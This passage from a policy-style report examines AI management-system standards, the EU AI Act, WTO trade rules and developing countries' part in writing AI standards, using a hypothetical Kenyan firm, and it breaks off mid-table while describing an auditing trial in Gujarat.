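The number of trade concerns about AI depends heavily on what one counts. The WTO's summary of its 2025 report, carried by the trade platform eTrade for all, says that 80 specific trade concerns have focused on AI. The full report counts a little over 71 concerns about AI-related goods, including chips, wafers, gallium and germanium, and members raised 38 of these in the TBT Committee. A trade concern over gallium matters to AI companies, but it has little to do with how anyone should test or manage an AI system. The report found no WTO dispute that directly addressed an AI-specific regulation.

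Even less information is available about services. By July 2025, the WTO's services council had received 811 notifications in total, 90 of them on digital regulation, and members had raised only six concerns there about the digital economy. The TBT Committee received a record 5,206 notifications in 2025 alone, according to Business and Maritime West Africa's *WTO TBT Members Mark Two Years of Verification Guidelines, Discuss Trade Concerns* (2026). An exporter of AI services is therefore much less likely to hear about a new rule in time than an exporter of AI goods.

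Developing countries use the TBT Committee a lot. Seventeen African members sent 46 percent of the 2025 notifications, or about 2,400, and Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda were among the ten most active members. Developing members also raised 60 percent of that year's 40 new trade concerns. But WTO members choose whether to call themselves developing, and the group includes China and India, so the 60 percent figure doesn't show that small, poor countries can follow AI rules closely.

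A three-year WTO project reported in April 2026 should make this easier by helping governments and exporters in Kenya, Namibia, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda use ePing, an online service that sends alerts about new product rules, according to the WTO (2026). The Kenyan scanner firm could learn of Canada's certificate rule through these alerts, but the project wouldn't give it an auditor.

The Committee has discussed AI mostly in sessions for sharing information. It held one on regulating emerging technologies in November 2023. In October 2025 it prepared sessions for that November on critical and emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors, according to the WTO's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025).

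At their meeting on 3–6 March 2026, members discussed 70 trade concerns, 18 of them new. The new ones covered subjects including cybersecurity, medicines, tyres and alcoholic drinks, and the published summary doesn't mention AI among them. Speakers at the meeting said developing countries lacked money, specialists and coordination for their quality infrastructure. In May, members still hadn't agreed on chairs for 15 committees that deal with goods, including the TBT Committee, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Goods Council Debates Tariff Rules, Trade Concerns and Multilateral Trade Reforms* (2026).

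### Do the rules protect developing countries or bind them?

World trade rules can help or hurt a country, even through the same article. Article 2.4 helped Peru because the Codex standard suited its fishing industry better than European law did. If an AI standard suited large foreign companies better than Kenyan patients, those companies' governments could use the same article against Kenya.

Kenya would have a good defence, however. Suppose it required medical AI to pass a test with questions in Swahili, and the relevant ISO standard contained no such test. Under the sardine ruling, a country challenging the requirement would have to prove that the ISO standard was enough to protect patients who speak Swahili. Kenya could also invoke Article 12.4, under which developing countries "should not be expected to use" international standards that don't suit their development, financial and trade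 needs. WTO rulings offer little guidance on how far this provision extends, but it clearly gives legal support for adapting standards to local capacity.

The Agreement limits how a country can adapt international standards. Kenya couldn't let its own firms follow a basic tier while requiring full certification from an Indian firm selling the same medical software there, because Article 12.4 doesn't excuse discrimination. The World Bank's dual regime can avoid this problem if foreign firms selling in Kenya can also use the adapted rule. Kenya would also have to notify other WTO members of the adapted rule if it might significantly affect trade, which would add work for a regulator with few staff.

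Few countries go as far as a legal case. By July 2024, WTO members had raised 835 concerns in the TBT Committee, while only 11 disputes had led to rulings under the Agreement. According to a 2025 WTO monitoring report, members often resolve their concerns without litigation. This makes the rules less threatening to a developing country that departs from an ISO standard, since rich countries are unlikely to sue over a small market, but also less useful to one whose exporters need help quickly.

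Enforcement has also become harder. The Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to appeal and leave the case undecided, unless both sides have agreed to arbitration. When Peru won its case, Europe could not block the ruling this way.

The rules therefore give developing countries useful protection against foreign governments that regulate AI products, and impose a fairly loose duty on them to use international standards in their own product rules. They do much less for firms that sell AI as a service. The Nairobi company can't rely on them against the Dutch retailer, because no government has required the certificate.

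## Whether AI standards are becoming a condition of market access

The Dutch retailer is imaginary, and it is hard to find out how many real buyers make the same request. Demand for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could come from legislation, public tenders or private contracts. ISO 9001 benefited from all three, including European product law from 1989. European law is also the best documented source of demand for AI standards, but the EU has chosen a standard other than ISO/IEC 42001.

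### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign firms

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the firms that develop these systems and sell them under their own name. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because of what it does, such as screening job applicants.

The Act also applies to foreign firms if someone uses their system's output in the EU (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). The European Commission's *Recital 22* gives the example of an EU company that sends data to a foreign contractor, which runs it through a high-risk system abroad and returns only the results. Without this rule, EU companies could avoid the Act by sending the work to another country.

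Suppose the 30-person Kenyan firm ranks job applicants for a Dutch employer. It receives the applications in Nairobi and sends back a ranked list. The firm is probably the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody in the Netherlands runs its software. Foreign suppliers must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, according to the *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* by the international law firm Bird & Bird.

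The company that sells complaint-sorting software probably has none of these duties, because sorting complaints for a shop is not one of the high-risk uses in the Act.

### What a harmonised standard does for a provider

Firms don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but a provider that devises its own way to comply with the Act has to convince the authorities that its method is good enough. If a provider follows a standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it complies unless they can prove otherwise, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses.

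The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and quality management. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts them. Once a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and decides whether to cite it. An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

Work on standards for the EU's AI Act is running late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. On 12 July 2026 they adopted their first standard for the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for AI providers. The standard gave firms no presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it three months later, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*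 (2026) says "This standard changes everything". The citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

The other standards were still in development a week later. A provider that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management, but still has to work out for itself how to meet the rules on accuracy or human oversight. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent. This would help foreign firms, which have to prepare for standards they may not be able to read yet.

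### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

The European Commission says that ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation set up an AI management system, but that the standard's goals and definitions are "not aligned" with the quality management system the AI Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard.

According to Smith's post about the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act. Smith adds that a harmonised standard can't let providers make arbitrary decisions, such as choosing from a list of controls as they do under ISO/IEC 42001. In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the Act.

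This removes some of the Kenyan recruitment firm's choices. Article 17 requires procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, monitoring the software after sale, and testing it before, during and after development. The firm can't skip incident reporting just because it considers the risk acceptable.

ISO/IEC 42001 has been adopted as a European standard, and British firms can already buy it as BS EN ISO/IEC 42001. But following it gives them no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because the Commission hasn't cited it. Firms that already have an ISO/IEC 42001 system can still reuse some of that work. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* says they can use a mapping between ISO/IEC 42001 and their obligations under the Act.

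Whether this reuse makes the certificate worth buying depends on how much extra business the certificate brings in. Suppose the Kenyan firm needs 120 days of staff time and 20 days of a European consultant to set up a system under EN 18286, which comes to $32,400 at the rates in the earlier cost example. If an existing ISO/IEC 42001 system halved the work, the firm would save $16,200. The certificate costs $42,550 over three years, so the firm would still be $26,350 worse off. At a profit of 20 percent, the certificate would have to bring in about $44,000 of extra sales a year to make up the difference. A firm that wants only to comply with the Act would therefore probably do better to start with EN 18286.

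The European Commission still says it prefers international standards where they fit the Act, and the European standards bodies can adopt ISO and IEC texts in full. When Smith wrote the post, ISO and IEC draft 24970, on how AI systems log events, was also going through the European process. International standards may enter European AI law more easily when they cover a narrow technical task than when they let a firm set its own goals.

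### The new dates, and who has to check

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI of 8 July 2026, sets the new dates. The table applies them to three imaginary Kenyan products from earlier examples.

| Product | Original date | New date | Who checks the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint-sorting software | None | None | Nobody, under the high-risk rules |
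| Software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | The provider itself |
| Tuberculosis software on a scanner | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Probably an outside body, under medical device law |

The last column matters most to whether foreign demand will create work for local auditors. Smith explains that for most high-risk uses, providers check their own quality management systems and technical documents. The main exception among the listed uses is biometrics, including some systems that identify people from their faces. The Act may therefore give Kenyans work as compliance managers and test engineers at exporting firms, but it will create little work for outside auditors.

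Where the Act does require an outside assessment, only bodies designated under it can carry out that assessment. A Kenyan certification body accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 could not assess high-risk AI for the European market on the basis of that accreditation alone.

The Omnibus also makes the rules easier for small exporters by letting all small and medium-sized providers set up a simplified quality management system, an option previously available only to the smallest firms. A company with 30 staff would normally qualify, since the usual upper limit is 250.

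Systems on the EU market before the new dates can stay there without further certification as long as their design doesn't change significantly. This will help firms that sell the same software for years, but it also gives them a reason to put off major redesigns, even ones that would make the software fairer to applicants. Most AI firms update their products too often to rely on the exemption for long.

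The scanner firm must comply with both medical device law and the AI Act. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* now requires the Commission to request standards that help firms comply with both together. If CEN and CENELEC finish these standards in time, the firm could avoid preparing much of the same evidence twice.

### What a public tender can demand

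A government can require its suppliers to meet ISO/IEC 42001 without writing the standard into law, and the TBT Agreement largely leaves it free to do so. It is unclear how many tenders name the standard, in either rich or developing countries. A count would also need to separate tenders that require a certificate from those that only reward one, because only the first kind excludes uncertified bidders.

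Suppose a Dutch city awards 60 points for price, 35 for quality and 5 for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The cheapest bidder gets all 60 price points, and the others get fewer in proportion. A certified Dutch firm bids $100,000. An uncertified Kenyan firm of equal quality can still win if it bids less than about $91,700, because its lead on price then outweighs the five points. If the certificate were worth ten points, the Kenyan firm would have to bid below about $83,300. If the city made the certificate compulsory, the Kenyan firm would be excluded whatever it bid.

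Compulsory certificates could do more damage in a developing country's own tenders. If a Kenyan ministry required ISO/IEC 42001 certification before local firms could easily get it, large foreign suppliers that were already certified might win the work by default. The ministry would then have shut Kenyan firms out of their home market without any action by a foreign government.

When a public buyer in Europe, such as a Dutch agency, buys a high-risk AI system, it needs a supplier that complies with the AI Act. Evidence that the supplier has a quality management system under EN 18286 would therefore be more useful to it than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The Act has no such alternative to ISO/IEC 42001 for software outside its high-risk rules.

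### What private buyers seem to want

Certified companies expect their customers to care about certification. Airship (2026), which sells customer communication software to businesses, announced in October that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help those businesses "streamline procurement". This is advertising, like Aventra's promise of shorter vendor reviews, but a company is unlikely to pay for an audit and then advertise a benefit that none of its customers want.

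The same announcement is also evidence that buyers don't generally require certification. Airship describes itself as one of the first companies in the customer experience industry to get certified, almost three years after ISO and IEC published the standard. Snode Technologies made a similar claim about South African organisations in July 2026. The complaint-sorting company sells to much the same kind of buyer as Airship, and if those buyers had been refusing uncertified suppliers, they would have had almost nobody to buy from.

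Both companies benefit from looking like pioneers, so they may exaggerate how rare certificates are. Even so, the evidence suggests that a certificate earns a supplier some goodwill, and perhaps a shorter questionnaire, but that suppliers can generally sell without one. Some large buyers may already require certification in contracts that aren't public, and a supplier that depends on one of those buyers would have to get certified.

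Buyers can also ask for or accept other evidence, such as an information security certificate, the supplier's own test results or proof that it follows the American government's free risk management framework. EN 18286 has added another option, and firms need help to tell the standards apart. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* (2026), a German guide, compares ISO/IEC 42001 with EN 18286 and explains which evidence now counts under the AI Act.

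By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points providers of these models to a code of practice instead, although following the code gives no presumption of conformity. A Kenyan company that builds its product on such a model could therefore be asked by buyers about the code, EN 18286 or ISO/IEC 42001, depending on what they think the law requires. The company gains less from any one certificate as these requests diverge.

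### How many certificates there are

Vendors that compile lists of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates counted about 350 worldwide in mid-2026. Their lists probably miss firms that never announced their certificates, and may include some certificates from unaccredited certification bodies. The count suggests that certification was still uncommon, but it is not reliable enough to rank countries.

Accreditation data would be better for counting certificates by country. The official survey for 2024 covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, according to GlobalSTD's summary. The next edition, described in Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), counts accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025, so it can't show what happened in 2026. Company announcements show that South Africa and Malaysia each have at least one certificate, but not the total in either country.

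ISO/IEC 42001 cannot be compared directly with ISO 9001 at the same age, because ISO's counts by country began only when the ISO 9000 series was six years old and had 46,571 certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 will be six years old at the end of 2029. To match that figure by then, its total would have to double about every six months from mid-2026.

But ISO 9000 had a head start from its British predecessor, which had about 6,000 certificates after eight years. ISO/IEC 42001 could match this by the end of 2031 if its total doubled only every 16 months. Its slow start is therefore weaker evidence against the parallel with ISO 9000 than the first comparison suggests. This is especially so because every factory could use ISO 9000 in the 1980s, while far fewer organisations have AI to manage now.

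Other management system standards offer a useful check, because most of them never became nearly as common as ISO 9001. These are some of the 2024 totals:

| Standard | Subject | First published | Certificates, 2024 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1987 | 1,474,118 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security | 2005 | 96,709 |
| ISO 37001 | Preventing bribery | 2016 | 9,952 |
| ISO 55001 | Managing physical and other assets | 2014 | 687 |
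| ISO 44001 | Working with business partners | 2017 | 110 |

Half of the 16 standards had fewer than 10,000 certificates, and five had fewer than 1,000. The survey is incomplete, but missing records can't explain differences this large. Without other information, we should expect a new ISO management system standard to gain few certificates.

ISO/IEC 27001 is probably the closest guide to how widely ISO/IEC 42001 would be used if it succeeded. Software firms use ISO/IEC 27001 to reassure customers who can't inspect their security, and it has about a fifteenth as many certificates as ISO 9001. Firms that sell software to banks could still find a standard with 100,000 certificates hard to avoid, even if most other exporters never needed it. That would be enough to put pressure on the Nairobi company.

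### When the platform holds the certificate

Many small AI companies rent a model from a large cloud or AI company rather than build their own, then add instructions, data and a user interface. Large platforms that sell such services hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. This has no close equivalent in the history of ISO 9001, where a Kenyan cable maker, for example, could not satisfy a German customer by showing its copper supplier's certificate.

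Suppose the complaint-sorting software runs on a model from a certified American platform. The Dutch retailer might accept the platform's certificate and ask the Nairobi company only a few questions about its own work. The company would save most of the $42,550 that a certificate costs in the earlier example. If 2,000 small firms relied on the platform's certificate in this way, the official count of certificates would include only one for all of them, and would greatly understate how widely buyers relied on the standard.

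The retailer would be taking a risk, because the platform's certificate covers only the platform's own management system. It doesn't cover the Nairobi company's instructions to the model or its tests on Swahili complaints, where many of the mistakes could arise. The law also limits this shortcut for high-risk uses. The Kenyan recruitment firm remains the provider of the system it sells under its own name, and its supplier's certificate doesn't give it the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

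Relying on platforms would also change who gains from the demand for certificates. The Nairobi company would avoid a large bill, but it would depend more on one foreign supplier, and the audit fees would go to whoever audits the platform. A retailer that cares mainly about the certificate might buy a complaint-sorting tool directly from the platform, and the Nairobi company could then lose the sale without being asked for a certificate.

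## Who writes international AI standards

The platform companies that hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can also spare engineers to help write the next AI standards, but the Nairobi company can't because it has only one test engineer. According to the agenda-setting argument, countries with few such engineers end up following rules designed for other countries' problems. How far that applies to AI standards depends on who writes them.

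### Committees joined and delegates sent

The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, part of its 2025 report on standards, gives participation figures from its survey with ISO. The figures below are averages per national standards body in each group for 2024, with medians in brackets.

| Income group | Bodies that answered | ISO and IEC committees joined | Delegates sent |
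|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 13 | 20 (3) | 9 (1) |
| Lower-middle | 28 | 41 (5) | 14 (3) |
| Upper-middle | 34 | 125 (48) | 65 (5) |
| High | 41 | 228 (70) | 525 (58) |

The last column counts people sent to the plenary meetings of ISO committees. It doesn't count the experts who draft texts in working groups, so the table shows who attends meetings more than who writes the standards.

A few very active bodies pull up the average in every group. Half of the low-income bodies joined three committees or fewer, and about five of the 13 joined none. High-income bodies joined 11 times as many committees as low-income ones on average, and 23 times as many at the median.

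The gap in delegates is wider still. High-income countries had only 35 percent of the bodies in the survey but sent about 89 percent of the delegates, an estimate we get by multiplying each group's average by its number of bodies. They sent more than two delegates for every committee they had joined. The other groups sent roughly one for every two or three, so they probably took little part in many of the committees they belonged to.

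It is less clear what counts as a committee. The World Bank reports 228 committees as 84 percent of ISO's active technical committees, and 20 as 7 percent. Those shares fit ISO's total of 270 technical committees. But the World Bank also says the figures include subcommittees, such as SC 42, and ISO has 509 subcommittees in addition to the 270 committees. Counting those in the total would lower the shares to about 29 percent and 3 percent. The same doubt applies to the claim in a World Bank (2025) press release that developing countries sit on less than a third of ISO's technical committees on average. The ratio between rich and poor countries is the same either way.

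Rich and poor countries also send different kinds of delegates. Companies supply 57 percent of the delegates from high-income countries but only about a fifth of those from low-income ones, where the standards body's own staff make up nearly half. These staff may know the voting rules very well but may never have tested an AI model.

Low-income countries are least represented on the committees whose work is closest to AI. They make up 1.4 percent of the countries on ISO's information technology committees, the lowest share in any of the 16 sectors the World Bank lists. Their share is 13 percent in food and agriculture, where they have more industry to represent.

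### Which countries belong to SC 42

SC 42 had 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020, according to an archived ISO page. By September 2025 it had 49 participating members and 26 observers. When it had about 40 participating members, 13 were developing countries: Azerbaijan, China, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ecuador, Egypt, India, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, the Philippines, Rwanda, Turkey, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Three of these are low-income, so SC 42 was more open to poor countries, at least on paper, than ISO's information technology committees usually are.

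Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were not among the 13, though some may have joined since. A full ISO member outside the subcommittee can still vote when a draft goes to the whole membership, but its vote counts only towards the limit on votes against.

Members don't always attend meetings. SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, had 47 voting members and 58 observers in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025). ISO/IEC JTC 1's *5-9 May 2025, Singapore* (2025) lists 29 voting members and six observers as attending. Ten of the voting members present were developing countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Ethiopia, Libya, Rwanda, Peru and the Dominican Republic attended as observers.

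The draft business plan lists more participation by developing countries and more virtual meetings among JTC 1's aims. Its strategy for increasing participation covers consumers, regulators and public workshops, but contains no separate measures for developing countries and no target.

### Who leads the drafting

A convener runs each working group, and a project editor keeps the draft and writes in the changes that the group agrees. These were the conveners in November 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1:

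| Working group | Conveners' countries |
|---|---|
| Basic concepts | Canada |
| Data | United States |
| Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| Uses of AI | Japan |
| Computational methods | China |
| Testing (joint) | United Kingdom |
| Health (joint) | Japan |
| Functional safety (joint) | Italy |
| Language (joint) | France and South Africa |
| Conformity assessment (joint) | Switzerland and Australia |

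SC 42 assigned ISO/IEC 42001 to the group on basic concepts. It gave the conformity assessment group the framework for certifying AI systems themselves, now numbered ISO/IEC 42007 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024), so that group may matter more to exporters in future. If buyers start asking for certificates for products as well as organisations, the group's choices will affect what the Nairobi company has to pay for.

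The language group is the most encouraging entry in the table for that company. SC 42 shares the group with ISO's committee on language and terminology, which supplied the South African convener. A requirement to report errors separately for each language would fit naturally into the group's work.

Americans hold the top posts. Wael Diab is chair of SC 42 until the end of 2027, according to ISO, and the American standards body runs the secretariats of both SC 42 and JTC 1. Philip Wennblom, an Intel employee, chaired JTC 1's meeting in Singapore.

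Few of the early editors came from developing countries. In October 2020, SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects. British experts edited four, French and German experts two each, and Japanese, Indian and Chinese experts one each. The list is old and doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001. An expert's nationality also doesn't always show whose interests they have in mind, because a multinational can have staff on several countries' committees.

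ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) makes a similar point about companies. Drawing on research from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, it warns that many delegations from the Global South lack the money and time to take part, while staff of large technology companies have disproportionate influence. It says these employees attend for up to 80 hours a week, which is hard to take literally for one person. But even one full-time participant can read every draft and answer every comment, whereas the Nairobi company's engineer could perhaps spare an afternoon.

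### Why drafting matters more than voting

SC 42's chair, Diab, advertises the principle of "one country one vote" in *AI Overview ISO SC42*, but a vote usually only lets a country accept or reject a document.

Suppose a Kenyan expert wants a testing standard to require separate results for each language a system serves. In the working group, the expert has to persuade perhaps 20 colleagues, and the editor can then add a sentence to the draft. If Kenya has nobody in the group, it can ask for the sentence in a comment when the draft goes out for a vote. The committee may reject the comment, perhaps because nobody at the meeting can explain why the sentence matters. Kenya could then look for a dozen other countries to help block the standard, but if it succeeded, it would lose the rest of the document and still not have the sentence.

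Voting also takes work. The World Bank notes that ISO expects participating members to vote on every official committee ballot. A country with few AI specialists will therefore often abstain or follow a country it trusts.

A vote is still worth having, because drafters who know that 13 countries could block a text have a reason to listen to them early. But the 13 have this influence only if they want the same thing, and developing countries often disagree.

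### China and the other developing countries

The World Bank Group's *Who Writes the Rules?* describes developing countries as "takers" of standards rather than "shapers". But China, a developing country by the income definition, clearly shapes standards.

In November 2026, China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are foundational standards on subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 are for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. China has also worked with other countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes. The regulator calls this the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI.

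The 78 standards can't all come from SC 42, because SC 42 had only about 100 documents, published or in progress, in September 2025, and the regulator describes work by 15 technical bodies across many industries. The regulator doesn't explain what counts as leading a standard, or how many of the 78 are finished. Still, even the 29 foundational standards alone are a lot for one country.

A large domestic system supports China's work on international AI standards. More than 400 people attended a three-day meeting of its national AI standards committee in December 2025, which included 12 working group meetings, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards. These participants can debate a proposal within China before the country submits it internationally.

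The World Bank's figures for upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China, show a similar imbalance. The 34 bodies sent an average of 65 delegates each, or about 2,200 in total, but the median was five. The less active half therefore sent at most 85 people, under 4 percent of the group's total. Total participation by developing countries could double even if most of them sent no additional delegates.

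India is another exception. Its standards bureau runs the secretariat of the software engineering subcommittee, which works with SC 42 on testing AI. Uganda and Ecuador have a vote in SC 42 but far fewer resources.

More Chinese standards may or may not help Kenya. Chinese experts might resist a costly requirement that would hurt small exporters everywhere. But China also has large AI companies that want to sell to Kenya. Kenya's interests in how strictly imported AI is tested may be closer to those of other importers, including some rich countries.

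### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China is also building institutions outside ISO. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body that China had proposed a year earlier. The founders include ten African countries, 12 Asian countries, Brazil, Cuba and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. Its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

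The organisation has announced no standards work. It could still affect ISO if its members began to coordinate their positions before votes in SC 42. China, Kazakhstan and Russia have all had votes there, but three votes are far fewer than the 13 needed to block a draft. If the organisation wrote its own standards, trade law would not require other countries to use them unless every WTO member could join in the work.

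In September 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The figure is now more than two years old, and some of the new organisation's African and Asian founders may have been among the 118. The count also does not measure participation in standards, because the seven were diplomatic initiatives, such as the G7 and G20 statements on AI. Rwanda, for example, could be left out of a G7 statement and still vote on every document in SC 42.

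### Ways to bring more countries into drafting

Wider participation wouldn't slow standards down much. In ISO's records, each additional country on a committee is associated with about three more days of development, so 30 more countries would add roughly three months to a process that takes years. The true delay would be even smaller if countries tend to join committees that are slow for other reasons.

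ISO's main remedy is to pay for delegates from eligible developing countries to attend meetings of committees and working groups that match their national priorities. This sponsorship is part of ISO's action plan for developing countries, which a dedicated ISO committee oversees, according to the World Economic Forum (2026).

The effect of a sponsored trip on a standard's text depends on the work done between meetings. An expert who attends once may arrive after the group has settled the main questions and leave before it returns to them. At the $70 a day assumed earlier for staff time in Kenya, half of one engineer's time for three years would cost about $23,000, and six trips at $3,000 each would bring the total to about $41,000. That would also pay for single trips for nearly 14 people. ISO could report more countries at its meetings if it paid for the 14 trips, but the one engineer would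 have a much better chance of becoming an editor.

Twinning pairs a standards body in a rich country with one in a poorer country. The World Bank report's team told CEN-CENELEC that twinning helps build the skills that technical committees require. A Kenyan official could learn from a German partner how to word a comment so that a committee accepts it. But the richer partner has its own interests, and a new member that relies on its advice may end up voting with it.

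Remote meetings remove the cost of travel. All six SC 42 plenaries from April 2020 to November 2022 took place online, so airfares can't explain why a country missed them. SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 at one of these plenaries, and much of the drafting took place in the same period. SC 42 has gained many members since then, but interest in AI has also grown, so the online meetings may have contributed little to the increase.

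The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes core standards for the internet, has gone further by taking decisions by email and, in principle, keeping participation open. Yet 80 percent of its participants in 2024 came from Europe and North America. Regular participants spend about nine hours a week on the work, and the organisation estimates that it takes 15 to 20 years to understand its processes well. Even without travel, nine hours would take up more than a day of the week for the Nairobi company's only test engineer.

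ITU offers fellowships, interpretation, training for newcomers and regional groups where neighbouring countries can prepare together. It also runs AI for Good, whose 2025 summit, held jointly with another UN event, attracted more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries, according to ITU. Attending a summit gives participants much less influence over a standard than editing one. ITU's fellowships and regional groups are more closely connected to drafting, but they help countries influence ITU's own standards, not ISO/IEC 42001.

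Regional bodies could pool scarce experts. If ten African countries can each spare an engineer for one day a month, the African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO) could put the equivalent funding towards one person who follows SC 42 closely. ISO lets outside organisations join a committee as liaisons, which can comment and nominate experts but can't vote. It lists 29 liaisons for SC 42, at least ten of them European, including the European Commission and a body for small businesses. It lists neither ARSO nor any other regional organisation from Africa, Asia or Latin America. Applying for liaison status would probably cost less than sending ten national delegations.

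Engineers can also contribute through groups that are already liaisons. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, invites people to inform SC 42's work by joining its working groups, without going through ISO. A Kenyan engineer with good Swahili test data might have more influence there than in a national committee that meets twice a year, though large AI companies can use the same route.

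There is very little evidence that any of these remedies has changed a standard. The World Bank describes ISO's sponsorship and ITU's fellowships but gives no example of a sponsored expert adding or removing a clause. It finds that countries are more likely to adopt standards they helped develop, but countries probably also choose to work on standards they already want.

India is the clearest example of a developing country other than China influencing SC 42. In 2018, it proposed a standard on managing the analysis of large datasets. SC 42 approved the project the next year, with an Indian expert, Gautam Banerjee, as editor, and the standard came out in 2022 as ISO/IEC 24668. India had a proposal ready and someone who could work on it for four years, and a country with neither would need help long before the first meeting.

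## Whether certification changes practice and builds safety capacity

A standard makes AI safer only if the organisations that adopt it change what they do. A company can write an AI policy, file it and carry on as before, which researchers call symbolic implementation. In substantive implementation, the company follows its new procedures in its daily work. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so most of the evidence on which kind to expect comes from older certificates.

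### Procedures on paper

ISO 14001 is a useful comparison because it too covers how an organisation manages a risk to other people, without limiting the harm itself. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied nine certified organisations in Canada. They tended to adopt the standard ceremonially, doing enough to look as if they conformed, but rigorous compliance often led to real improvements. An organisation can evidently be certified in either case, though nine organisations are too few to show how common each is.

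Christmann and Taylor argue in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (2006) that such standards work only if certified firms comply with them. Audits are supposed to ensure this, but auditors who work from samples can miss lapses. Suppose the Nairobi company changed its software 200 times in a year and skipped its own required test ten times. An auditor who examined ten changes at random would have about a 59 percent chance of finding no skipped tests. Fernández points out in the trade press that managers who want a certificate only to win tenders or impress the market often end up with a system that is just good enough to pass.

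As with exports, it is hard to isolate the effect of certification because companies choose whether to seek it. *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry* finds that, among software companies from 1997 to 2002, the more cost-effective and export-oriented ones were more likely to seek certification of their development processes under the capability maturity model. Selection can also make certification look less effective than it is. A factory that applies for an environmental certificate because a regulator has just fined it may look worse than its uncertified neighbours even if the certificate helped.

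Firms have more reason to change if customers reward them for it. *Do third-party certifications work in a weak institutional environment* (2020) examines whether certification might even harm the performance of firms from countries with weak institutions. Summarising their research in *Do certifications help companies from developing markets*, Lamin and Livanis conclude that firms in rich countries tend to gain more from certificates. Customers may assume that firms from countries with weak institutions sell poor products, and this prejudice can outweigh the information in the certificate. The prejudice matters less in established industries, but AI is a new one, so a Kenyan AI company would be among the firms that Lamin and Livanis expect to gain least.

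That is hard to reconcile with the trade research in which developing countries gained most from their own ISO 9000 certificates. But the trade studies use national totals, mostly for goods, while Lamin and Livanis measure firm performance. Neither kind of research shows whether firms changed their practices. Still, if buyers discount a Kenyan company's certificate no matter how carefully the company earned it, the company gains little by doing more than the auditor demands.

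### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its auditor, so a strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

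Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who measured their pollution in three visits a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified each team every two years, and an audit firm could keep a client for only three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and some auditors were probably inventing measurements. Plants that reported what they paid averaged about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000.

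The trial covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
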